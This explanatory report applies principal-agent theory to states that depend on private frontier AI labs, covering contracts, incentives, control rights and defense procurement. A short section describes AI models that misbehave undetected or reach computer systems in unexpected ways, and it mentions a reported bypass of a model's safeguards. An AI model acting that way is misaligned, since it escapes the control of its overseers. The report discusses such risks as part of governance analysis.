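# Principal-agent problems between governments and private labs in a national AI project

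## Why does a state that relies on private AI labs have a control problem?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job, cannot fully see how the agent does it, and does not share all of the agent's interests. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters have it with members of parliament. Economists developed the theory largely for firms and insurers, and political scientists later used it to study how legislatures control the agencies they delegate power to.

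A small number of private companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and governments want those models for intelligence work, cyber operations and military planning. A state that does not build its own models has trouble controlling the companies that supply them, because those companies know the product better than it does, have other customers to please, and can influence the officials who watch them. In this report, a "national AI project" is any arrangement in which a state directs, funds or depends on frontier AI development for strategic ends, whoever owns the lab. Labs have a similar problem with governments, since a lab that gives a model to an intelligence service has little ability to see what the service does with it.

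### How the United States obtains frontier AI in late 2026

The United States has no single government AI project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three possible builders of advanced AI: large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led project of allied states. The US government relies on the companies, which raise the money, train the models and own the results. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

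Government agencies then buy access to the labs' models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The two later had a dispute over which uses the company could forbid.

Beyond its purchases, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. On 29 September the White House added a second order and an accord with the industry. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super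 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

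The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on labs. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, describes the arrangement as "state access without formal state control" and cites reports that several AI executives already believed the government expected early access to their models, whether or not any law required it.

### What the state cannot see, and what it cannot settle in advance

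*Asymmetric Information in Principal–Agent Relationships*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, defines the relationship as one in which the principal cannot fully observe the agent's actions and, sometimes, the information the agent holds.

Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe, and economists call the resulting temptation moral hazard. Suppose a ministry pays a lab to spend two months trying to make a model misbehave before delivery. The lab could spend two weeks instead and write a report that looks much the same. A related worry reached the courts in 2026, when a divided federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a designation that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough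 that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version.

The usual remedy is to pay for results, but this becomes impractical when failures are hard to observe. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough testing costs a lab an extra $10 million and reduces the chance of a visible failure from 25 percent to 5 percent. If the contract sets a penalty P for a visible failure, skimping on testing raises the expected penalty by 0.20 × P, so a lab that cares only about money will test thoroughly when P is at least $50 million. Now suppose most failures happen in secret settings or go unnoticed, so that the two probabilities differ by only 2 points. The penalty would then have to be at least $500 million, and few suppliers would sign that contract. A ministry therefore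 needs to monitor the work itself more closely when it can learn less from results.

Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. When a ministry signs a contract for a lab's current model, the lab may know that the model reads one dialect badly, or that a much better one will be ready in three months. Hidden information that exists before the contract leads to adverse selection. Suppose two labs bid for the same work, and only one has spent heavily on securing its model. The ministry cannot tell which one, so it will not pay extra for security. The more secure lab finds better terms with private customers, and the ministry is left with the less secure one.

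These gaps cause trouble when the government and the lab have different goals. A government may want a model's skill at breaking into networks kept secret, for example, while the lab wants to sell that skill to security firms. But *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) points out that differing goals are not enough by themselves, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can still control the agent. The paper also describes an easily overlooked problem, which is that both sides may know a fact that no outside party can verify. The ministry's analysts and the lab's engineers may agree privately that an update made the model worse at their task, and the ministry may still be unable to prove to a judge that the model fell below "reasonable performance".

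Contracts also can't cover every situation that may arise. A contract that leaves some situations unsettled is called incomplete, and the rights to decide what it leaves open are called residual control rights. Oliver Hart did much of his work on such contracts. Suppose a ministry licenses a model for translation, and the next version turns out to be good at finding flaws in software. If the contract doesn't settle whether the ministry may use it for that, whoever holds the residual control rights decides.

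The government and Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026 over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to The Cairo Review, the government directed a temporary restriction on access because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic held that the issue was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The technical facts remain secret or in dispute. The Review puts more emphasis on the fact that nobody could say who had the authority to release, delay or restrict the model. In practice, control depends heavily on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run it.

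### Where the standard theory does not fit

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, take six core assumptions of the theory from the political scientist Gary Miller:

1. The agent's actions affect outcomes for the principal.
2. The principal cannot observe those actions directly and has to judge by results.
3. The agent pursues its own interest and may shirk.
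4. The principal is a single, unified actor.
5. Both sides know the rules of the game, and the agent behaves rationally within them.
6. The principal has the stronger bargaining position and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Wuttke and colleagues test the list of assumptions against AI systems that handle tax returns or benefit claims. The assumptions about effects, observation and self-interest fit a company that supplies a state with little adjustment, but the rest fit poorly.

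The US government is hardly a unified principal. The Pentagon buys models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST are responsible for building a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered". In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced its own task force, which will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. One lab may therefore deal with the same state as customer, examiner and prosecutor. It can anger one office by satisfying another, or play the offices off against each other.

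It is also unclear whether the parties share knowledge of the rules. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised a decision process during the Fable 5 affair.

The assumption about bargaining power fails most visibly. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the draft gave the government 90 days with a model; the signed order gives it 30. That looks like a principal accepting its agent's terms, but Trump said at the time that the United States led China and he wanted nothing to hinder that lead (Fortune, 2026). The government may therefore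 have shortened its own inspection for fear of falling behind, with or without pressure from the industry.

There are deeper reasons to doubt the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Wuttke and colleagues draw on work by Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl on the competence-control dilemma: a principal wants a capable agent, but an agent with far more expertise than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. Dependence also grows over time, because a ministry that lets its own experts go cannot easily take the work back. Even a principal that moves first may not use its advantage. *The (Negligible) Benefit of Moving First*, by Whitford, Bottom and Miller, reports experiments in which people in the principal's role made large concessions toward an equal split and agents were sometimes willing to punish principals, contrary to the theory's predictions. (The six assumptions also come from Miller's work.)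 Bargaining in an experiment is weak evidence about ministries, but it counts against treating the strong first mover as the normal case.

The state still has power over the labs, which need its help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets, as The Cairo Review notes. The Chinese state has many more means of control, including model registration and the allocation of computing power. The Review judges that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington but cannot compel good research. A lab that loses its best people under pressure will serve the state poorly even if it obeys.

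Principal-agent theory casts one side as principal and the other as agent, but a government and a lab are each in some respects the other's principal. Frooman, who writes on business ethics, uses the terms "hat swaps" and "role dualism" for such relationships. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. A lab that accepts this help delegates part of its security to an agency whose effort it cannot observe.

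The same reversal occurs when a lab sells a model under a usage restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses, and the buyer runs it on a classified network. The government also has hidden information, because it keeps its benchmark for "covered" models secret from the companies whose release schedules depend on it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that firms will share what they know only if they trust that neither the AI regulator nor another agency will use it against them. When a lab lacks that trust, it withholds information and the state knows less.

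The relationship between states and labs is messier than the simple case the six assumptions describe. That is a reason to change the model but keep asking the same questions. *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models* (2012) presents the theory as a highly flexible family of models with no single fixed set of assumptions, and economists have long had versions with several principals.

### A disloyal company and an unfaithful machine

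Much recent writing also applies principal-agent vocabulary to the relationship between people and the AI systems that act for them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the user has authorised and whether the agent must report back. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likens the difficulty of supervising increasingly complex systems to moral hazard. It likens the inner workings of a model, which even its maker cannot easily interpret, to adverse selection.

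A state needs different remedies for a lab and for the lab's AI systems. A company can sign a contract, lose money, face a lawsuit and worry about its reputation. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system has no intentions in the way a company does, and that it departs from what the principal wants because of flawed data or badly specified objectives. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A ministry can fine the lab but not the model, so correcting the model depends on whether the lab knows how.

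A state that buys AI delegates to a lab, which in turn delegates to a model, and either link can fail on its own. A loyal lab may deliver a model that misbehaves in ways the lab never detected, or a lab that fully controls its model may use it for ends the state dislikes. The promises of December 2026 concern both links. The internal controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and the board committees are meant to check whether the companies keep their word.

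### What each side wants

A state wants capability, secrecy, freedom to use what it has bought, and a lead over rival states. A lab wants revenue, a good reputation, and continued control of its own affairs, and it usually has a mission it takes seriously. Some of these aims are compatible. Neither side wants foreign spies to steal the model weights, and a government eager to get ahead of China has reason to let companies release products quickly.

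When a general-purpose product can be used as a weapon, the government's interest in secrecy conflicts with the lab's interest in revenue. An agency gains most from a model that finds software flaws if its adversaries have nothing similar, but a lab earns most by selling the model widely. The lab may still be the more cautious of the two. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review cites press reports that the NSA was meanwhile using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

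A government's freedom to use a model can conflict with the lab's mission and reputation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, so it can fairly object to a supplier's veto over lawful operations. A company can also fairly decline to build something it thinks is dangerous, particularly where it believes the law has not kept up with the technology.

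A state wants assured access to a private lab's AI, but the lab is independent, and money can both weaken and strengthen the state's leverage over it. A $200 million contract is small beside the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from investors, so losing the contract alone would put little pressure on the company. Exclusion from Pentagon work costs it far more, because defense contractors must also stop using its product in that work. Anthropic estimates the damage in the billions, though no court has confirmed this. A lab also answers to its shareholders, another set of principals whose claims the government cannot cancel.

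### An invented case

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model that reads satellite images and intercepted messages and warns of an attack across its border. A domestic lab offers a version of its commercial model, and the ministry has twelve testers and six weeks to test it. They can test it only on past crises, where it does very well, possibly because accounts of those crises were in its training data.

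The lab's engineers know that the model sounds too certain when messages are garbled, but they consider the flaw minor and leave it out of the sales documents. The contract requires the lab to keep testing after delivery. In the second month, the lab moves most of its testing team to a product launch, but its monthly reports keep the same format. The ministry that bought the model would like stricter terms, but the lab's negotiators know that the only comparable lab is foreign. The trade ministry urges the lab to sell the same model abroad, while the intelligence service tells it not to.

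Suppose a lab sells a ministry a model for a warning system, on the condition that nobody uses it to choose targets. The ministry agrees and installs the model on a classified network that lab employees may not enter. After an update, the model can also break into an adversary's radar, which the contract doesn't cover. The ministry's lawyers argue that it bought the model itself, not just a warning system, and the lab's lawyers disagree.

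One night the model reports an attack with 97 percent confidence, but there is no attack. The lab suspects that an officer fed the model false targeting data, and the ministry suspects that the lab did too little testing. Both may also have kept to the contract, and the model may have done something neither had foreseen. The logs that might show the cause are classified, and only the lab's engineers could interpret them. The contract expires in ninety days, and the analysts who used to do this work by hand have taken other jobs.

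## What can a contract make an AI lab do?

A ministry that cannot watch a lab's engineers at work can still choose how to pay the lab, what to test before it pays, and which rights to buy. Economists have studied these choices for decades, mostly for utilities, weapons and prisons. Their models assume that the buyer can describe at least the basic product. That assumption fits frontier AI less well, because a lab starting a large training run does not know in detail what the finished model will be able to do.

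### Paying for cost

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses every dollar the contractor spends and adds a set fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays one agreed sum, and the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, treats both as cases of one formula, in which the contractor's net return is a fixed sum minus a share s of its cost. The buyer can set s anywhere from 0 (cost-plus) to 1 (fixed-price).

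Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out which cost share is best for a government that knows less than the firm. Let C be the cost in the firm's accounts, and B what that cost would be if the firm made no special effort to save. Only the firm knows B. Effort, e, lowers the cost one for one, so C = B − e. Effort also burdens the firm in ways that never appear in the accounts, such as taking up managers' time or making engineers drop experiments they wanted to run. Suppose this burden equals e²/2, so that each further saving is harder than the last.

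The firm's profit is then a fixed sum, minus s(B − e), minus e²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort saves the firm s and costs it e, so the firm chooses e = s. Under a cost-plus contract (s = 0), the firm makes no effort to reduce costs. Under a fixed-price contract (s = 1), it chooses e = 1, which is efficient because the last unit of effort saves 1 and costs 1.

A fixed price has a drawback when the government doesn't know B. Suppose a ministry wants a model for its own use and thinks it is equally likely to be dealing with an efficient lab, for which B is $500 million, or an inefficient one, for which B is $600 million. Full effort saves either lab $100 million but has a hidden cost to the lab of $50 million, so the inefficient lab needs at least $550 million to sign a fixed-price contract. Because the ministry can't tell which lab it is dealing with, it has to offer $550 million to be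 sure the lab will sign. The efficient lab would have signed for $450 million, so it keeps an extra $100 million, which economists call an information rent.

| Contract | Payment to the efficient lab | Payment to the inefficient lab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | $500m | $600m | $550m |
| Fixed price of $550m | $550m | $550m | $550m |
| Lab bears half its cost | $512.5m | $562.5m | $537.5m |
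| Lab chooses: $450m fixed, or cost-plus | $450m | $600m | $525m |

In this invented case, cost-plus and the fixed price cost the ministry the same on average. Sharing the cost equally does better, because it gives the lab some reason to economize while leaving it less rent than the fixed price would. Letting the lab choose between cost-plus and the fixed price does better still. The inefficient lab would lose $100 million at the fixed price, so it picks cost-plus, and a small extra payment is enough to get the efficient lab to accept the fixed price. The lab's choice therefore reveals whether it is efficient. Laffont and Tirole's best scheme is a longer menu of this kind, with a fixed price for the most efficient firm and some cost sharing for all the others. Designing it takes a lot of information, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper on his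 Nobel prize, reports a result by Rogerson that a menu of just two contracts captures at least three quarters of the benefit under certain assumptions. Under such a menu, a high cost, or even an overrun, does not prove that the government wrote a bad contract.

The table leaves out risk because Laffont and Tirole assume that the government and the firm care only about averages. Risk matters when luck affects the cost and the firm dislikes risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a formula for this case. The best share here is s = 1/(1 + rσ²), where r measures the firm's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of its cost. When rσ² equals 1, the firm should bear half.

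How far this applies to a frontier lab depends on the size of the contract. A company as rich as Anthropic is unlikely to demand a premium for bearing the risk on a $200 million contract, so the main cost of a fixed price to the state is the rent it pays. But if a training run used up a large part of a lab's money, the lab itself would not know B and would want the state to share the risk.

Laffont and Tirole also assume that the government can observe the cost, C, which is doubtful for a lab. A lab uses the same chips, researchers and failed experiments for commercial customers and for the government, and how much of their cost it charges to the government is largely an accounting decision. A cost-plus contract gives the lab a reason to charge as much as it can. A fixed price removes that reason, but Tirole warns that it works only if the government keeps its word. Officials who see a contractor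 make a large profit may want to take it back, and a firm that expects this will not bother to economise. A lab that trains cheaply under one contract can also expect a lower offer for the next, so it has reason to hide how little it needs to spend. Tirole also warns that a firm that keeps its savings may cut costs by lowering the quality of the product.

### Paying for what the ministry can measure

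Quality suffers even when a buyer rewards performance instead of cost savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher paid this way has reason to stop teaching whatever the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity or good writing.

Suppose a lab splits its effort between capability, e₁, which benchmarks measure, and safety, e₂, which nobody can measure well. Its payoff is

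b·e₁ − (e₁ + e₂ − 4)²/2

where b is the ministry's payment for each unit of capability. Because of the squared term, the lab likes to do four units of work in total even without extra pay, perhaps from professional pride. Every unit beyond four costs it more than the last.

If b is 0, the lab does four units and does not care how it divides them. The ministry can ask for two of each and get them. If b is 2, moving a unit of effort from safety to capability earns the lab 2 and leaves its total effort, and therefore its cost, unchanged. The lab therefore moves all its effort to capability, then adds more until another unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when e₁ − 4 = 2. It does six units of capability and none of safety, for a payoff of 12 − 2 = 10.

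The ministry's bonus raises the lab's total work by half but ends its safety work. If the ministry needs both capability and safety, so that the model's value to it is e₁ × e₂, that value drops from 4 to 0. Even with a bonus of b = 0.01, the lab does 4.01 units of capability work and none of safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when one vital task cannot be measured, a fixed payment is best even for a contractor that does not mind risk. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays cause a lot of trouble. Commercial construction contracts often do, because the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work.

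Better measurement of safety would change the outcome. If the ministry could pay 2 for each unit of either task, the lab would do six units in total and again be indifferent to how it divided them, so the ministry could ask for three of each. The two rates would have to match, because if the ministry paid 2 for capability and 1.9 for safety, the lab would still do no safety work.

The result also weakens if the tasks help each other. Tools that show why a model fails may help engineers make it more capable, in which case a reward for capability also encourages some safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a larger optimal reward for capability. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A ministry could pay the lab by results and pay a separate testing institute a flat fee. This helps with testing, but the ministry cannot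 outsource the hundreds of small choices during training that affect a model's safety.

A more serious difficulty is that the ministry is not a frontier lab's only customer. Suppose businesses already pay the lab 2 for each unit of capability. A flat fee from the ministry then does not bring the lab back to two units of each, because the businesses' payments still lead it to choose six units of capability and none of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to another remedy, restricting the agent's outside work, and find that such limits should be tightest where the agent's performance is hardest to measure. In practice that would mean limiting a lab's commercial launches, and few labs would accept this for a $200 million contract.

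The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that a lab can shift effort freely between the tasks and that the market pays nothing for safety. In practice, business customers pay for reliable models and labs worry about scandals, so the incentive to favor measured capability is probably real but weaker than in the example.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny 1997) asks when a government should do a job itself. In its model, a manager can look for ways to improve quality or to cut costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat. The contract is too vague to cover either, so the manager's freedom to act depends on who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval but has to bargain with it to get paid for an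 improvement. A public manager needs approval for both.

In an invented example, a shortcut in training takes $10 million of effort to find, saves $30 million, and lowers the model's quality by an amount worth $25 million to the state, for an overall loss of $5 million. An improvement also takes $10 million of effort and is worth $25 million to the state, for an overall gain of $15 million. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split equally any gain they bargain over.

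A private lab keeps the whole saving from the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut and makes $20 million. It also makes the improvement, because its half of the value, $12.5 million, covers its effort. Together, the lab and the state gain $10 million. If a public manager runs the lab, the government can replace her and carry out part of each idea without her. If that part is half, she gets a quarter of the gain, which is $1.25 million for the shortcut and $6.25 million for the improvement. That is too little for her to pursue either, so the total gain is zero, compared with $10 million under private ownership.

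If the improvement is worth only $15 million, the private lab's half no longer covers its effort. The lab takes the shortcut and skips the improvement, which leaves the two sides $5 million worse off, so public ownership is better. Public ownership is also better with the original figures if nobody can replace the manager. She then gets $12.5 million for the improvement and only $2.5 million for the shortcut, so she makes only the improvement, for a gain of $15 million. In the model, private supply is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

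Hart and colleagues describe a case of cost cutting under a vague contract. ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it planned to pay guards less. The contract listed the kinds of staff to hire, but it was loose enough for ESMOR to hire former warehouse guards. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training requirements outright, and the immigration service had done little about it.

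The same authors favour private firms for making weapons, because a buyer can write down what a weapon must do and because innovation matters a great deal. They would keep foreign policy and the armed forces in public hands. Nobody can list in advance what a foreign ministry will have to do, so a private contractor could charge more each time the government changed its policy. A private owner of nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid. A general might also turn on the government, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it has to wait for a private company to break its contract.

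Frontier AI has something in common with both groups. The ministry can test a model that translates intercepted messages, much as it tests a weapon on a range. A model that helps plan operations is more like a foreign ministry, because its tasks change with events. Innovation matters at least as much as it does in weapons, which favours private labs. But it is hard to write a contract that rules out shortcuts such as thinner safety testing or weaker protection of the weights, which favours public ownership.

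Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly, one in a way that favors private ownership and the other in a way that favors public ownership. Hart and colleagues assume that the government is the only customer, while a frontier lab has many, and they note that competition for customers who can judge quality gives a private firm the right incentives. Businesses will notice bad answers and leave, but they will not notice poor work on a classified task. Very few people can train frontier models, so a public lab's researchers might be close to irreplaceable, which is when public ownership does well. Being hard to replace helps only if the state lets researchers bargain for a share of what they create, which ordinary government pay scales do not allow.

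### What the instruments can bind

Most federal purchases in the United States follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a large rulebook with standard terms. It allows fixed-price contracts, cost-reimbursement contracts, and incentive contracts, under which the two sides share any overrun in a ratio agreed in advance (s in the cost model). Standard terms are good at holding a lab to things an accountant or inspector can check, such as prices, delivery dates and bookkeeping. They also let the government end a contract when it no longer wants the work. They cannot make a lab put its best researchers on the ministry's problem or bid on the next contract.

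An "other transaction" agreement is a contract outside the FAR. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The Pentagon may use one for a prototype if at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part, or if the project qualifies in another way. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, so any frontier lab probably qualifies too. If a supplier wins the prototype agreement in a competition and completes the prototype, the Pentagon can award it the follow-on production without another competition. The agreement can bind a lab to anything the two sides write into it, including terms about testing or updates that no standard contract contains, but it lacks any protection that the government's negotiators forget to include.

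The Pentagon used such an agreement in its 2025 deal with Anthropic, a two-year prototype with a $200 million ceiling. The ceiling limits what the Pentagon can spend, but the Pentagon has committed to very little of that amount. According to Breaking Defense (2025), its AI office signed similar deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and would pay the full amounts only if it exercised all its options. MeriTalk reported the office's announcement that the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The signed agreements may be more precise, but a court would struggle to decide whether a lab's work met that description.

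Commercial licence terms are the conditions a lab sets for all its customers, sometimes with changes for a government. A licence allows certain uses, and the lab keeps residual control rights over all others. Labs use licences to forbid particular uses, while an "any lawful use" clause leaves that decision to the government. A licence legally binds a ministry, but the lab can seldom check compliance on a classified network.

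Acceptance tests are checks a product must pass before the buyer pays. They bind the lab to measured performance on the day of delivery. The Academy's paper distinguishes goods that buyers can judge before buying from goods they can judge only by using them. When buyers can judge quality first, a firm that makes a better product sells more of it, so the government can reward quality separately from low costs. When they cannot, strong rewards for low costs lead to poor quality. A good acceptance test helps because it lets the government judge part of an AI model's quality before buying. Paying by the amount of use has a similar effect where users can tell good answers from bad, as analysts who check translations can.

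An acceptance test is of little use for tasks where failures are rare or hidden, and a lab that knows the questions can train the model to pass. The result also applies only to the version tested, so a ministry has to add terms that either freeze that version, which soon falls behind newer models, or require new tests after each update.

Rights in data and weights determine what a ministry keeps if it falls out with the lab. Under US defense rules, the government's rights in technical data and custom software have long depended on who paid for development, and are broad where the government paid for everything and narrow where a company did. Private investors paid for today's frontier models, so the government generally gets only the rights it bargains for. It could insist that the lab install the weights on government servers and let the government run and adapt them for a set number of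 years. Hart and colleagues observe that such a right of use may matter more than legal ownership. A ministry with its own copy could keep working if the lab withdrew, but it would need its own chips and engineers, and rights to the existing weights would not give it the next model.

A contract can also forbid the lab from training on the ministry's data. The ministry would find a breach hard to prove, and once a model has learned something, removing it is difficult. Keeping the data on government machines protects it better than a clause like this does.

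### Light contracts and their critics

The Pentagon has quickly expanded its use of other transaction agreements, which carry fewer requirements than standard procurement contracts. Its yearly spending commitments under these agreements for prototypes and production grew about tenfold between fiscal years 2016 and 2024, to more than $18 billion, according to GAO. In March 2025 the defense secretary made the agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's software track.

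Supporters have a good argument that flexible agreements could attract firms that otherwise avoid selling to the military. Firms without a defense business told GAO that they stayed away because of disputes over intellectual property, slow awards, and the expense of a separate accounting system that only the government requires. A frontier lab has plenty of other customers and little reason to put up with any of this. A contract that takes two years to negotiate would also deliver an outdated model. According to GAO's 2026 assessment of weapons programs, earlier reforms meant to speed up development had left the Pentagon with "slow, linear development approaches". If neither side can describe the product in advance, a short, flexible agreement lets them find out what the model can do before they commit to more. The result on several tasks also gives some support, because a flat payment for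 a trial gives the lab no incentive to focus on whatever the ministry measures.

Critics point out that the government gives up a lot of information. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototype agreements led to production, because it does not track the standard contracts that follow them. GAO also looked at 18 weapon systems that began under such agreements, though this sample is too small and selective to represent the rest. Ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which officials said would help them see costs more clearly and lower the risk of overpaying. A lot of money can depend on a light agreement. The Army awarded Microsoft a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion for soldiers' augmented-reality headsets, then scaled it back after technical problems and delays.

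Light contracts also depend on good testing, and the Pentagon now has less of it. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's finding that a May 2025 order cut the Pentagon's independent test office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one fast track for new weapons, and its staff warned that the armed services could use such tracks to avoid legally required tests. The defense secretary expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. A fast track is a development process, not a type of contract, so a program can have both a light agreement and thorough tests. But a ministry that asks its suppliers for less paperwork needs more testers of its own, and the Pentagon has been cutting both paperwork and testers.

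One compromise, based on the ten programs that planned to switch, is to use a light agreement for the trial and a stricter contract before the military comes to rely on the product. That works well for a missile, because someone has to decide to start production. It is harder with AI, because a lab replaces its models every few months and a ministry can use a prototype in its daily work for a year without anyone deciding that the trial is over.

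## What does defense contracting show about dependence on private suppliers?

The Pentagon has bought complex weapons from private companies since the Second World War, and auditors have recorded much of what went wrong. Many of the failures began after a healthy competition among several companies to develop a weapon. The winner learned things about making and repairing it that nobody else knew, so the government had no other company to turn to for the next contract.

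### Bidding low and making it up later

A company may offer to develop a weapon for less than it expects to spend, because it will be the only firm able to build the weapon afterwards. Defense economists call this buying in. Suppose two firms each expect developing an aircraft to cost $1 billion. One bids that amount and loses to the other, which bids $700 million. The winner later sells the government 200 aircraft, and without a rival it can charge $3 million more for each than it could in a competitive market. The extra $600 million is twice the $300 million it lost on development.

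*The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962) studied twelve early weapons programs and found that development cost on average 220 percent more than predicted. *The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns* (Christensen, Searle and Vickery) cites a later study of 197 programs, which found average cost growth of 20 percent and no improvement from reforms between 1960 and 1990. The two studies measured growth differently, so the lower figure does not prove that forecasts improved. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 46 of the 72 major programs with cost data reported increases totalling $122.08 billion, and 16 reported decreases totalling $47.3 billion.

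Overruns can have causes other than a contractor deliberately bidding low. Some of the latest increase comes from the Navy's plan to buy more aircraft carriers. Officials also have reasons to accept a low estimate. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the budget process makes them secure money years ahead, before they understand the program, and they hurry to commit it so that it does not go to another program. By 2025 the estimate for the Air Force's Sentinel missile had risen by nearly $35 billion, to more than $129 billion, even though Northrop Grumman had no rival to underbid when it won the development contract.

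Buying in can also go badly for the bidder. In 2011 Boeing underbid the European owner of Airbus for a new Air Force tanker. The contract capped what the government would pay for development and set prices for later aircraft in advance, so Boeing could not raise them to recover its money. It has booked more than $7 billion in losses on the tanker. Delays to the new tanker have also forced the Air Force to keep tankers that are 40 or 50 years old in service, according to GAO.

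High profits on production may, however, be a way to reward innovation. *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (Rogerson, 1989) argues that because a government cannot write a contract for a good idea, it lets the firm with the winning design earn generous profits when it builds the weapon. If that prize is worth $400 million and two firms have equal chances, each will spend up to $200 million of its own money to win it. Rogerson looked for evidence of these prizes in share prices, which moved when the Pentagon announced the winners of large aerospace contracts.

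On this view, an auditor who removes the excess profit on production also weakens firms' incentive to invent. But the same profit rules lead firms to design weapons that will win the contest and to care less about operating costs.

### Repairs that only the maker can do

A weapon needs repairs for decades, and the people who repair it need drawings, manuals and software. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) uses the term "vendor lock" for when a program must rely on the original maker because the government never bought enough technical data, or the rights to use it. All five programs in the study had this problem, but GAO chose programs with known disputes over data, so the sample is not representative of other programs.

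The F-35 fighter is the most expensive example. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time a US F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 38 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Military maintainers cannot repair serious corrosion without contractors' help because they lack the data they need to do so. GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon work out which data it needed and what they would cost. The F-35 program released a strategy in July 2025, but GAO still considered the problem unresolved in June 2026.

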